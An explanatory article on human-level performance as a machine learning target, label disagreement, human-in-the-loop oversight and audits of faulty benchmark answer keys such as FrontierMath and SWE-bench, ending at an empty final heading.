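# Human-level performance as a target for machine learning, and whether a human in the loop is an endpoint or a stopgap

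## What human-level performance and a human in the loop mean

Human-level performance (HLP) is the score people get on a task when their answers are marked against the same reference answers used to score a machine learning system. Researchers have long treated a task as done once a system scores higher than people do. A human in the loop is a person who must decide or approve before a system's output takes effect. Both ideas matter when an organisation hands part of a job to a machine, because someone has to decide how good the machine should be and what happens to the people who did the work before.

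A phone factory might photograph each phone at the end of the line and use a program trained on earlier photographs to classify it as scratched or not scratched, a job inspectors used to do by eye. The program's builders can try to match the inspectors or to beat them. They can also improve the inspectors' own performance by getting them to agree on what counts as a scratch. Once the program works well, the factory has to choose whether to have an inspector keep checking its results.

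The case resembles real ones. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, wrote *AI Versus Human-Level Performance* (2020), the first of several public letters on the subject, while running Landing AI. The company automates visual inspection for manufacturers. His team had built systems to detect scratches and dents, and had found that expert inspectors sometimes disagreed about whether a mark was a scratch.

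### A score against somebody's answers

A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "scratched" or "not scratched" for a photograph. During training, the program predicts the label for each photograph and compares its prediction with the actual label. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the difference the loss, and training adjusts the program to reduce it. Ground truth is the set of labels that the builders treat as correct. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026), an introductory guide, warns that defining ground truth is much simpler than obtaining trustworthy labels. The test set is made up of labelled examples that the builders keep out of training and use only for scoring.

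Human-level performance (HLP) is the score people get on the same test as the model. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, Ng supposes that one person, the ground-truth labeler, labels every phone in the test set, and a second person then labels the same phones. If the second person disagrees with the first on 1 phone in 10, HLP is 90%.

In this setting, the 90% figure measures how often two labelers agree, so it does not mean that people get one phone in ten wrong. The first labeler would score 100% only because she wrote the answer key, and if the two swapped roles, she would score 90%. The figure also depends on how the factory writes the key. If it takes labels from three inspectors and treats the majority answer as ground truth, each inspector is marked wrong only on phones where both colleagues disagree with her. That cannot happen more often than her disagreements with either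 colleague alone, so her score against the majority is at least as high as her score against either colleague, and probably higher, even though her judgment has not improved.

Ng explains that such disagreements can arise when labelers all agree that a scratch under 1 mm does not matter and that one over 3 mm does, but label the scratches in between inconsistently. The ground truth for a 2 mm scratch is then whatever the ground-truth labeler happened to think. Ng had seen the same problem in speech recognition, where one transcriber writes "um" and another writes "erm" for the same hesitation, and each is right only relative to the transcript someone chose as the answer key.

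HLP is still useful as a measurement. Ng uses it to help estimate Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach with the inputs available. If a photograph is so blurred that careful inspectors cannot tell a scratch from a reflection, a program that sees only the photograph may well be unable to either. Researchers also publish human baselines, which measure how a stated group of people performed under stated conditions. The conditions matter because inspectors at the end of a night shift with two seconds per phone will set a baseline that is easy to beat. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's convention of counting a problem as solved when the best system, working alone, passes the human baseline.

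### Three meanings of "human-level"

The phone program and the inspector look at the same sort of picture, and there is no evidence outside the picture to show who is right. When people call a program human-level in a case like this, they mean it agrees with the reference labels about as often as another person does. Such agreement can be useful, but a program can increase it by learning the habits of the person who made the labels.

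In cancer diagnosis, ground truth can instead come from an outcome that does not depend on how anybody reads the image. Ng points out that the person who labels an X-ray may also have the result of a biopsy, a laboratory test of the patient's tissue, while the program has to learn to diagnose from the image alone. A radiologist who works from images and scores 90% against biopsies has been wrong about one patient in ten. A program that scores 95% on the same images has found something in them that the radiologist missed. Measuring accuracy against an independent outcome gives "better than a human" a much firmer meaning than measuring agreement between people can.

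Some tasks mix the two. The phone factory could buy a gauge that measures the width of every scratch to a tenth of a millimetre, which would give it an independent outcome for width. But someone at the factory would still have to choose the width at which a scratch starts to matter, presumably by considering which phones customers send back.

Human-level performance can also mean ability across a whole job, which is probably what most people outside the field have in mind when they hear that a machine has reached human level. Ng argues that outperforming radiologists on a test set hardly proves that a hospital should use an X-ray program, because administrators also care about safety, bias and performance on rare classes, and he doubts that beating HLP is even feasible on some of those. For example, if 5 phones in a test set of 1,000 have cracked glass, a program that misses all five but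 gets everything else right scores 99.5%. An inspector who scores 95% but never misses a cracked phone is arguably better at the job. She may also do things the test set doesn't measure, such as noticing a new kind of damage or getting somebody to fix the machine that is causing the scratches.

Some benchmarks try to get closer to whole jobs. *UpBench* (2025), for example, tests AI agents on work from a real labour market. But even these benchmarks consist of tasks that someone has separated from a job and found a way to grade. So reaching human level in agreement does not show that a system has reached it in accuracy, and neither result shows how well the system would do the job.

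### Who decides

The vocabulary of loops owes much to the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts armed robots by what a person has to do before they fire, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article on military AI in the United States, gives the same terms in a more general form. On the phone line they come out like this:

- **Human in the loop.** The program marks a phone as scratched, and the phone goes nowhere until an inspector confirms it.
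- **Human on the loop.** The program sends scratched phones to repair by itself, while an inspector watches a screen and can reverse a decision or stop the line.
- **Human out of the loop**, or full automation. The program sorts every phone and acts on the result, and nobody watches.

Full automation concerns the single case. People at a fully automated factory still choose the width that counts as a scratch, and they may pull a few sorted phones each day to see how the program is doing. Such checks come late, though. As the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes, a reviewer who samples decisions after the fact may find an error only once it has done its harm. (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, watches over the way EU institutions handle personal data.)

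These terms describe how a system is designed, which can differ from how it is used. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a difference. The EDPS applies similar reasoning to office decisions. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it. Its example is a program that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers were formally in the loop, since they kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the program.

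A related distinction is between a system that advises the person making a decision and a system that makes the decision and consults a person. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first kind with a physician who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a painful knee. A program suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She can reply that the pain is acute and has to come first, or she can say that she did not know about the diabetes and change the prescription. Without the program, she would still treat the patient. A program that recommends videos is an example of the second kind. People may correct it when it shows something inappropriate, and it takes the corrections into account, but it still chooses what to show. In testing, the video program's accuracy by itself is a reasonable measure of how well the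 arrangement works, but accuracy is a poor measure for the physician's program because what matters there is how her patients do.

Natarajan and colleagues place factory work on both sides of this line. They would have a program detect known defects, with inspectors confirming where needed, but would leave quality assurance as a whole to people, who design it using the patterns of defects that the program finds. Because detecting defects is part of quality assurance, whether a person should stay can have one answer for the 2 mm scratch and another for the factory's whole approach to quality. People who disagree about it are sometimes thinking of different levels of the work.

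Sources disagree on what "human in the loop" means. Natarajan and colleagues reserve the term for systems in which the program decides and a person guides or corrects it, and they call the physician's arrangement "AI-in-the-loop". Cheng and Cheng (2026) adopt the same usage in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*. Human Rights Watch uses "human in the loop" for a person whose command the machine needs. Readers therefore have to check each time who makes the final decision.

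Many working systems split the cases by deferral, deciding those they are confident about and passing the rest to a person. A phone inspector, for example, would get the blurred photograph of something that might be a hair but would never see a spotless phone.

### Endpoint or stopgap

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation from synergy. Augmentation means that a person with a system does better than the person alone. Synergy, or complementarity, means that the two together do better than either does alone. If the inspector scores 90%, the program 94% and the pair 92%, the factory has augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average across 106 experiments.

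In these invented figures, the inspector gets better results with the program's help, but their combined results are worse than the program's alone. The factory has to decide whether she should stay.

Those who see the human in the loop as an endpoint think the person should stay even if the system becomes more accurate than she is, while those who see her as a stopgap think she should stay only until then. As long as the pair shows synergy, both sides would keep the inspector on accuracy alone. They disagree once she no longer improves the result. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if a person would do best by always following the system's advice, it is unclear why she should take part in the decision at all, ethical and legal considerations aside. A defender of the endpoint view therefore needs a reason other than accuracy, such as a requirement that some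 person answer for the decisions. A defender of the stopgap view has to explain what "more accurate" means and who gets to certify it. For example, a program that scores 91% against the ground-truth labeler's answers agrees with that labeler more often than the second labeler does, but that alone would be a poor reason to dismiss every inspector.

Ng holds that builders should usually raise HLP rather than beat it. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure teams of people and AI systems as well as the systems on their own, and *UpBench* reports a similar proposal from Haupt and Brynjolfsson. Human Rights Watch comes closest to treating the human in the loop as an endpoint. It called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extended its warnings to their use in law enforcement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for people who can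 override or stop high-risk AI systems. Cheng and Cheng lean towards seeing the human in the loop as a stopgap. They expect human intervention to shrink as reliability improves, and suggest that when people keep approving similar actions, those actions may be safe to automate. Ng has described five degrees of automation, from people working alone to a system working alone, and a business can stop at any of them. The EDPS adds a condition that applies to both views. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into production until its builders have fixed it.

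## Why raising human-level performance can matter more than beating it

Ng's advice to raise human-level performance rather than beat it does not rule out an older use of the measure. Engineers can treat the error rate of the best available people as an estimate of Bayes error and use it to work out what is limiting a model's performance. This short calculation also shows why human scores become much less useful once a model has surpassed them.

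### What a human score tells an engineer

The engineer needs the model's error rates on its training examples and on a development set, a batch of labelled examples that the builders keep out of training and consult while they adjust the model. Avoidable bias is the training error minus the estimated Bayes error, so it measures how far the model falls short even on examples it has already seen. Variance is the development error minus the training error, so it measures how much worse the model does on new examples. A larger model or longer training tends to reduce bias, while more training data tends to reduce variance.

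In one of Ng's teaching examples, a team of experts who discuss each case gets 0.5% of cases wrong, and one person working alone gets 1% wrong. The model gets 0.6% wrong on the training set and 0.8% on the development set. Bayes error cannot be higher than the team's 0.5%, so the engineers use that as their estimate. Avoidable bias is then 0.1 points and variance 0.2 points, so they should probably look for more data before they build a larger model. If they had used the single person's 1%, they would have calculated a meaningless avoidable bias of minus 0.4 points.

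Now suppose that the model improves until it gets 0.3% wrong in training and 0.4% in development.

| | Earlier model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Team of experts | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One person | 1% | 1% |
| Training error | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Development error | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Avoidable bias | 0.1 points | unknown |
| Variance | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

The team's 0.5% is no longer a useful estimate of Bayes error, because the model gets only 0.4% wrong on examples it has never seen. Bayes error must be about 0.4% or less, but the engineers can't use a human score to find where in that range it falls. If it is 0.05%, avoidable bias is 0.25 points and they should try a larger model. If it is 0.28%, avoidable bias is 0.02 points and they should go back to collecting data.

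In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft handbook for engineers, Ng (2018) explains whose score to use as human-level performance. On an imaginary X-ray task, a person with a little training gets 15% of images wrong, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors 2%. Ng uses the team's 2%. The choice hardly matters while the model gets 40% wrong. Once the model is down to 10%, an engineer comparing it with the junior doctor might conclude that it had nothing left to gain, even though the team's result shows that it could still improve by at least 8 points.

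People who are good at a task can also supply accurate labels and explain to engineers how they got right what the model got wrong. This help diminishes as the model improves, but it doesn't end as soon as the model's average error rate falls below theirs. For example, if people get 10% of a set of noisy audio clips wrong and the model gets 8% wrong, people may still be better at very fast speech, and their transcripts and error rate on those clips remain useful. Ng says that progress is usually slower on tasks where people can hardly ever spot the model's mistakes, such as predicting film ratings or delivery times. *Why human-level performance?*, a set of notes on his teaching, says that accuracy typically climbs quickly towards human level and then flattens as it approaches the limit set by Bayes error.

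### The argument for raising HLP

All these calculations count every mismatch with the answer key as a mistake. That is right for a doctor who misses a tumour, but not for a transcriber who writes "erm" where the key has "um". Mismatches of the second kind led Ng to change his advice, which he did in two letters a week apart in November 2020. *AI Versus Human-Level Performance* questioned the value of beating people on a benchmark. A model might score 91% against noisy labels where people score 90%, but Ng had found such wins only occasionally useful in commercial work. *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* gave his argument.

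Labelers who look at the same photographs as the program often disagree, which pulls HLP below 100%. A model can then beat people by learning which way they tend to disagree. Ng works through an example in a third letter, *Data-Centric AI Development*. Suppose transcribers write a speaker's hesitation as "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time, whatever the recording sounds like. Two transcribers will both write "um" on 49% of clips (0.7 × 0.7) and both write "erm" on 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58%. A model that always writes "um" matches the transcribers' labels on 70%, which beats HLP by 12 points without making the transcripts more useful to readers.

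The same calculation works for any split. If a share *p* of transcribers use the more common spelling, two people agree on *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of clips and the model scores *p*, so the model leads by (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*). The lead is zero when the two spellings are equally common or when everyone uses the same one, and it peaks at 12.5 points when three-quarters of transcribers write "um". Ng's example is therefore close to the largest lead a model can gain from a choice between two spellings without transcribing speech any better.

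A meaningless lead on some words can also hide worse performance on the words that matter. Suppose a test grades 1,000 words, of which 200 are hesitations. A second transcriber matches the answer key on 116 of the hesitations, and the model matches it on 140, a lead of 24 words. The model could then make 20 more errors than the transcriber on the other 800 words, including names and numbers, and still beat HLP.

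Disagreement between transcribers also distorts the estimate of Bayes error. With the current key, no predictor can exceed 70% accuracy on hesitations, because nothing in the recording reveals which spelling the transcriber chose. Bayes error on those clips is therefore 30%, but using the human error rate as the estimate would give 42%. If the transcribers agree to always write "um", Bayes error on those clips falls to zero, even with the same recordings. The builders may therefore be able to remove part of an apparent limit on prediction by writing a transcription rule.

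In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, phone inspectors disagree about how to label scratches between 1 mm and 3 mm, so they choose a single size, say 1.5 mm, at which the label switches. Human-level performance rises because the inspectors agree more often. The program also improves because it no longer has to learn from near-identical scratches with opposite labels.

How much consistent labels improve the program depends on how much data the factory has. With consistent labels, the program only has to find the gap between the largest scratch that counts as fine and the smallest that counts as a defect. *Data-Centric AI Development* puts the error in this case on the order of 1/*m* for *m* examples. With inconsistent labels, the two groups overlap and the program has to average over contradictory examples, so its error shrinks only on the order of 1/√*m*. To cut its error to a tenth,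 the program would need about ten times as many photographs with consistent labels and about a hundred times as many with inconsistent ones. With 1,000 examples, Ng makes sure the labels are consistent before he does anything else. With a million, a builder may be able to tolerate noisy labels because the program can average over them.

In the slides *The Data Centric AI Approach*, Ng describes the ideal as a fixed function from input to label, with every label consistent with it. *Why is data definition hard?*, a set of notes on Ng's teaching, explains how to get closer to that ideal. Several people label the same few examples, and where they differ, they discuss the definition with the engineers and subject experts until they agree. If the labelers say the input lacks the information needed to decide, the team considers changing the input, which might mean better lighting in a phone factory.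 The team repeats the exercise until agreement stops rising much.

Some of the program's higher score afterwards comes only from removing contradictory answers from its test. But the factory also gains a program that learns from fewer photographs, and managers who know what "scratched" means when the program reports it. Beating HLP will be harder, since people now score close to 100%. Ng is happy with that because he thinks a better program matters more in practice than beating people.

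### Objections

Inspectors can agree with each other and still label phones wrongly. If they all passed every phone, they would always agree, and HLP would be 100%. Even a sensible-looking rule, such as rejecting phones with scratches over 1.5 mm, may be wrong if customers keep returning phones with 1.2 mm scratches.

Some benchmarks have official answers that most people would reject. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on 117 people. The benchmarks covered subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral judgment, and each item had one official answer. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time, but the figure was 45% on a benchmark of supportive and unsupportive language, where guessing would have given 50%. One item in that benchmark, "There's nothing wrong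 with the quotations or discussing her art", is officially "unsupportive", but participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A program could learn the official answers perfectly and still misread what most people mean.

In Ng's defence, one wrong rule is easier to fix than a different rule for each inspector. If returns show that customers dislike 1.2 mm scratches, the factory can change one number and relabel the phones with scratches between 1.2 mm and 1.5 mm. It could not do that while each inspector had her own threshold. But this only helps if somebody checks the rule against outcomes such as returns, and Ng's letters leave that step out.

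A deeper objection is that there may be no single right label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of how people and models identify sexist posts in several Arabic dialects, reviews earlier work on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement on that task persisted as researchers collected more ratings, whereas careless mistakes alone should have averaged out. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) uses the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or different points of view, and distinguishes it from errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button.

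Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a method from survey research to tell the sources of disagreement apart. They write the label that person *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

*Y*<sub>*ijt*</sub> = *μ*<sub>*j*</sub> + *β*<sub>*j*</sub> + *ρ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *σ*<sub>*ijt*</sub>

where *μ* is the true label, *β* is error that comes from the difficulty of the item, *ρ* is the person's lasting tendency and *σ* is a passing slip. Their illustrations come from fact-checking. One labeler correctly marks a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as true on both occasions, while another, who knows less medicine, gets it wrong both times. A labeler who correctly marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one day and as false on another has merely slipped.

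In a phone factory, each term in the equation would need a different fix, such as a better camera for blurred photographs or a break for a tired inspector. A written threshold of 1.5 mm mainly addresses the inspectors' lasting tendencies, which are the subject of Ng's example. Difficult items are particularly awkward for anyone who relies on HLP, because two people can make the same mistake on the same item and so appear to agree. Chew and colleagues also build a second version of the model, in which the true label may differ from person to person, and offer a test of which version better fits a given set of labels.

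Ng's approach can handle some of this disagreement. In his first letter, he concedes that nobody can confidently transcribe certain mumbled clips, and the course notes suggest a third label, "borderline", for phones that people cannot agree on. A factory is also entitled to decide what it will sell, so if it counts a 2 mm scratch as a defect, an inspector who disagrees loses nothing important. That defence fails when the system will affect the people who disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* cites research showing that labelers' beliefs and identities shape what they find offensive. If two groups of readers disagree about whether a remark is sexist, requiring all labelers to give the same answer means adopting one group's view.

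The argument does not apply to a radiologist whose readings the hospital checks against biopsies, because agreeing more often with her colleagues will not by itself correct her misreadings. This exception covers only data whose labels come from an outside result. The course notes point out that when the label comes from another doctor, HLP again measures how well one doctor predicts another.

Setting standards also costs money, because someone has to pay several inspectors to label the same phones and then argue about them. Ng accepts that revising a million labels is much harder than revising a thousand. To save money on X-rays, his handbook suggests that a junior doctor label most of the images and take only the harder ones to experienced colleagues. For large data sets, the course notes suggest that a small group settle the definition before the other labelers receive instructions. Software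 can now do some of the checking too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that five AI models checked 50 complex benchmark tasks for less than $15 in total, though experts still have to review the findings.

### Faulty answer keys in 2026

Few labels get as much scrutiny as those in the public benchmarks that AI companies use to compare their models. Audits in 2026 found serious faults in three of the best-known benchmarks.

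FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. The answers should not depend on opinion, and expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness. Epoch AI also had a random sample reviewed a second time and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after a further human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed. Together these made up 42% of the original 350, about eight times the rate suggested by the second human review.

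Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. On the corrected problems, all the models' scores rose and their ranking stayed much the same. The old version was therefore still a fairly good guide to which model was best, but it understated how close the models were to expert mathematicians, which is what any comparison with human level depends on. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), however, cites an audit of a benchmark for writing database queries in which correcting the questions and reference answers could change which method came out ahead.

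For programming, the answer key is usually a set of automated tests. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a problem in real software and the code from before the problem was fixed, then runs hidden tests on the model's solution. OpenAI released it in 2024 with 500 problems, chosen from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed, with three engineers assigned to each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required a detail missing from the description, such as a function named `get_annotation`.

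That 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500. A programmer who had never seen the solutions would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%. A model could score higher if its training data included the answers. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail, remembered from training, that the parameter had appeared in around version 4.1 of Django, the software being repaired. This helped it pass the test, much as always writing "um" helps a transcription program, but did not make it any better at repairing unfamiliar software.

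OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and then audited that too. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher concluded that 200 tasks were broken, while experienced engineers, five to a task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

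Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 of the 731 tasks (72.6%) are sound. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers picked this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A bad answer key can evidently raise a score as well as lower it, and a developer who knows only that the key has faults cannot tell which way to adjust the score.

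The errors in FrontierMath got past expert reviewers, whereas the fault in Ng's letters came from people applying different thresholds to the same scratch. Agreement between a problem's author and a reviewer is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than one might hope. Ng's practical advice still applies. When a capable solver disagrees with the answer key, the builders learn more from finding out why than from trying to gain another point.

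The people who do the checking have to agree on standards too. OpenAI's engineers and its agents reviewed the same flagged tasks but arrived at 249 and 200. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard to grade proofs by AI systems. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch, but some proofs were so close to that line that the final scores remained slightly uncertain.

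### When labels are preferences or come from other models

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's preferences. A labeler reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. No test can confirm the choice, and there is usually no exact written rule for making it. According to Xu and colleagues, Zhang and others found in 2025 that people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two such data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors. If that is right, clearer instructions and better training for labelers could remove only a small part of the disagreement. The rest would come from labelers who understood the task but wanted different things, such as a shorter answer or a warmer one.

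Raising HLP would then mean removing the slips and recording the differences that remain. Most major public data sets keep no such record. Either one person labels each example, or the builders merge several people's choices into one. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained on merged labels gets the same reward for a decisive choice whether the labelers agreed or were split. They recommend recruiting labelers as a survey recruits respondents, so that they reflect the people the system will serve, and publishing each labeler's answers separately. Where a system has to settle on one answer, they point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling and record the dissenting opinions. They acknowledge that this costs more, and that telling a real difference of opinion from an error is still hard in practice.

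The scoring can change as well. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. A model that always picks A matches 70% of individual choices and beats the 58% rate at which two people agree, as with "um". Some researchers instead compare the shares a model predicts with the observed shares and add up the differences, a measure called the Manhattan distance. *What Majority Labels Hide* mentions its use in a series of shared tasks on learning from disagreement. A model that is certain of A is off by 0.3 on A and 0.3 on B, for a total of 0.6, while a model that predicts 70% and 30% scores 0, the best possible score. With this measure, a model no longer gains by ignoring the minority, and "better than a human" would have to mean better at predicting how a group of people will answer.

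Other labels now come from models, or depend on models to find their mistakes. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. An automated method flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the dataset's test set as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the human label wrong in 191 of them. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The paper attributes the differences mainly to the models' different thresholds for calling a label wrong. Phone inspectors with different thresholds would disagree in the same way, and the remedy may also be the same, which is to decide what counts as a wrong label before counting the errors.

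Agreement between models is harder to interpret than agreement between inspectors, because models often learn from the same material and can pick up the same mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) shows how far mistakes can spread. It applied item response theory to 114 models on seven benchmarks of preferences and multiple-choice questions. This statistical method from educational testing relates each test-taker's ability to the chance of getting each question right, so a question that strong candidates miss and weak ones get right tends to stand out. Of the 200 items flagged most strongly, 95% had bad labels. Some of these labels came from mechanical rules that consistently applied the same wrong answer. Others were copied unchanged from older data sets, and some questions had no single defensible answer.

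One leading reward model, a model that scores other models' answers during training, agreed with these bad labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. According to the study, this is consistent with the model having seen the benchmark in training, or with its builders having tuned it too closely to that benchmark. On those items, it would have scored higher than its rivals by being wrong more often. Automatic checks may miss such errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found reference answers that passed their checks because the program that produced the answer and the program that checked it shared the same error.

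It helps to have labels checked by someone who did not learn from them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) did this for MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations whose original answers were produced with help from a language model. AI auditors reviewed each answer five times and flagged it if at least four reviews found fault with it. The researchers then inspected flagged cases by hand. Some answers used the wrong facts about the patient or combined the right ones incorrectly. Some questions had no possible answer, and for those the researchers proposed "N/A" as the correct label, so that a model would earn credit for declining to answer. Physicians agreed with the auditors in all seven of their reviews. Although the sample was small, the researchers took this agreement as reason to recompute the benchmark's labels on a larger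 scale and have physicians adjudicate the results.

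## When exceeding human performance is the right target

Even with a reliable answer key, a claim that a program has beaten human performance depends on who took the test and the conditions researchers set. Different people or conditions can easily change the human score by more than the program's winning margin.

### The human score on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, such as "cowboy boot" and "red fox". In the yearly contest based on it, a program named five categories for each photograph and scored a point if the right one was among them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared the 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, with two people.

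The first labeller practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of them wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. The second labeller practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Almost half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list of 1,000. The organisers had expected this kind of trouble, so they relied on trained labellers.

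A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a program with a 4.94% error rate and called it the first published result to surpass humans on this task. The human figure was the first labeler's 5.1%. The gap of 0.16 points is two or three photographs in 1,500. With a sample that size, the labeler's long-run error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%, so the program had roughly tied with one well-practised person. The paper did caution that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

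Both labelers worked on 204 of the same photographs, and their results show how much depends on whose score counts as human.

| Who is being scored | Photographs wrong, out of 204 |
|---|---|
| Second labeler | 24 |
| Average of the two labelers | 17.5 |
| First labeler | 11 |
| GoogLeNet | 10 |
| Both labelers together, wrong only if both are wrong | 5 |

GoogLeNet beats "human level" on three of these four definitions and falls far short of it on the last. But nobody could achieve that last score without knowing which labeler to believe for each photograph.

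The first labeler and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of errors, which the overall error rates don't show. Fine distinctions, such as those between the more than 120 breeds of dog in the collection, caused 37% of the labeler's errors and only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects, such as the sunglasses on a standing person, caused about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the labeler's. GoogLeNet was probably the better choice for identifying dog breeds even in 2014, when its overall error rate was higher than the labeler's.

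Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made the comparison more thoroughly in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They spent a year on it with five trained labelers, who first recorded every category that applied to each of 40,000 photographs. Five years after models were first said to have surpassed people, only the newest models matched the best of the five labelers. On the 590 categories of objects, people still beat the best model by 4% on the original photographs and by 10% on a newer set. Models kept improving, and *When does dough become a bagel?* reports accuracy above 97% for the best ones. Nearly half of their remaining supposed mistakes turned out to be correct, although human reviewers found 40% of them obviously wrong.

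### Choosing the people and the conditions

Recent benchmarks differ widely in whom they test. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar games, and *VISTA* (2026) describes its human baseline. The organisers recruited 486 members of the public without regard to special skills and gave each game to ten people who had never played it, with a hard limit of 30 minutes. They kept a game only if at least two people finished it. The baseline for each level is the upper median of the number of actions taken by first-time players who completed it. If only two of the ten completed a level, the baseline would be the higher of their two action counts, so a system that "matched people" would have matched the second-best player out of ten.

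*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts had the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

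A target set by the best human attempt rises as more people try. If experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve, the better of two will average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten will average 1.54. A system could therefore beat the best expert score on a task that two people attempted but fall short on an equally hard task that ten attempted.

Leaving out failures has a similar effect. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how long people take on various problems, then uses those times to state the length of problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. Its new human data came from volunteers in the researchers' professional networks, who succeeded in 495 of 733 attempts. The paper used only the successful attempts to estimate times. That makes sense for timing a solution, but the estimates describe capable people when they succeeded.

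A human baseline also depends on the tools people were allowed to use. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) includes six research-engineering tasks on which people had eight hours to get the best score they could. The pass mark for AI systems was the average score of people who had worked between seven and nine hours. Those people had access to AI tools, which the study warns may have raised their scores. That pass mark may be about right for judging whether a system can replace an engineer working with an AI assistant, but too high for a comparison with unaided human ability.

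Paying people for correct answers seems to matter less, at least on short questions. *ChatBench* (2025) ran one pilot that paid participants a flat fee and another that added rewards for correct answers. On mathematics, the rewards raised average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons, and the overall gain was about 3 percentage points. A gain of that size would still have been more than enough to reverse the ImageNet result of 2015.

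### Proposals for better baselines

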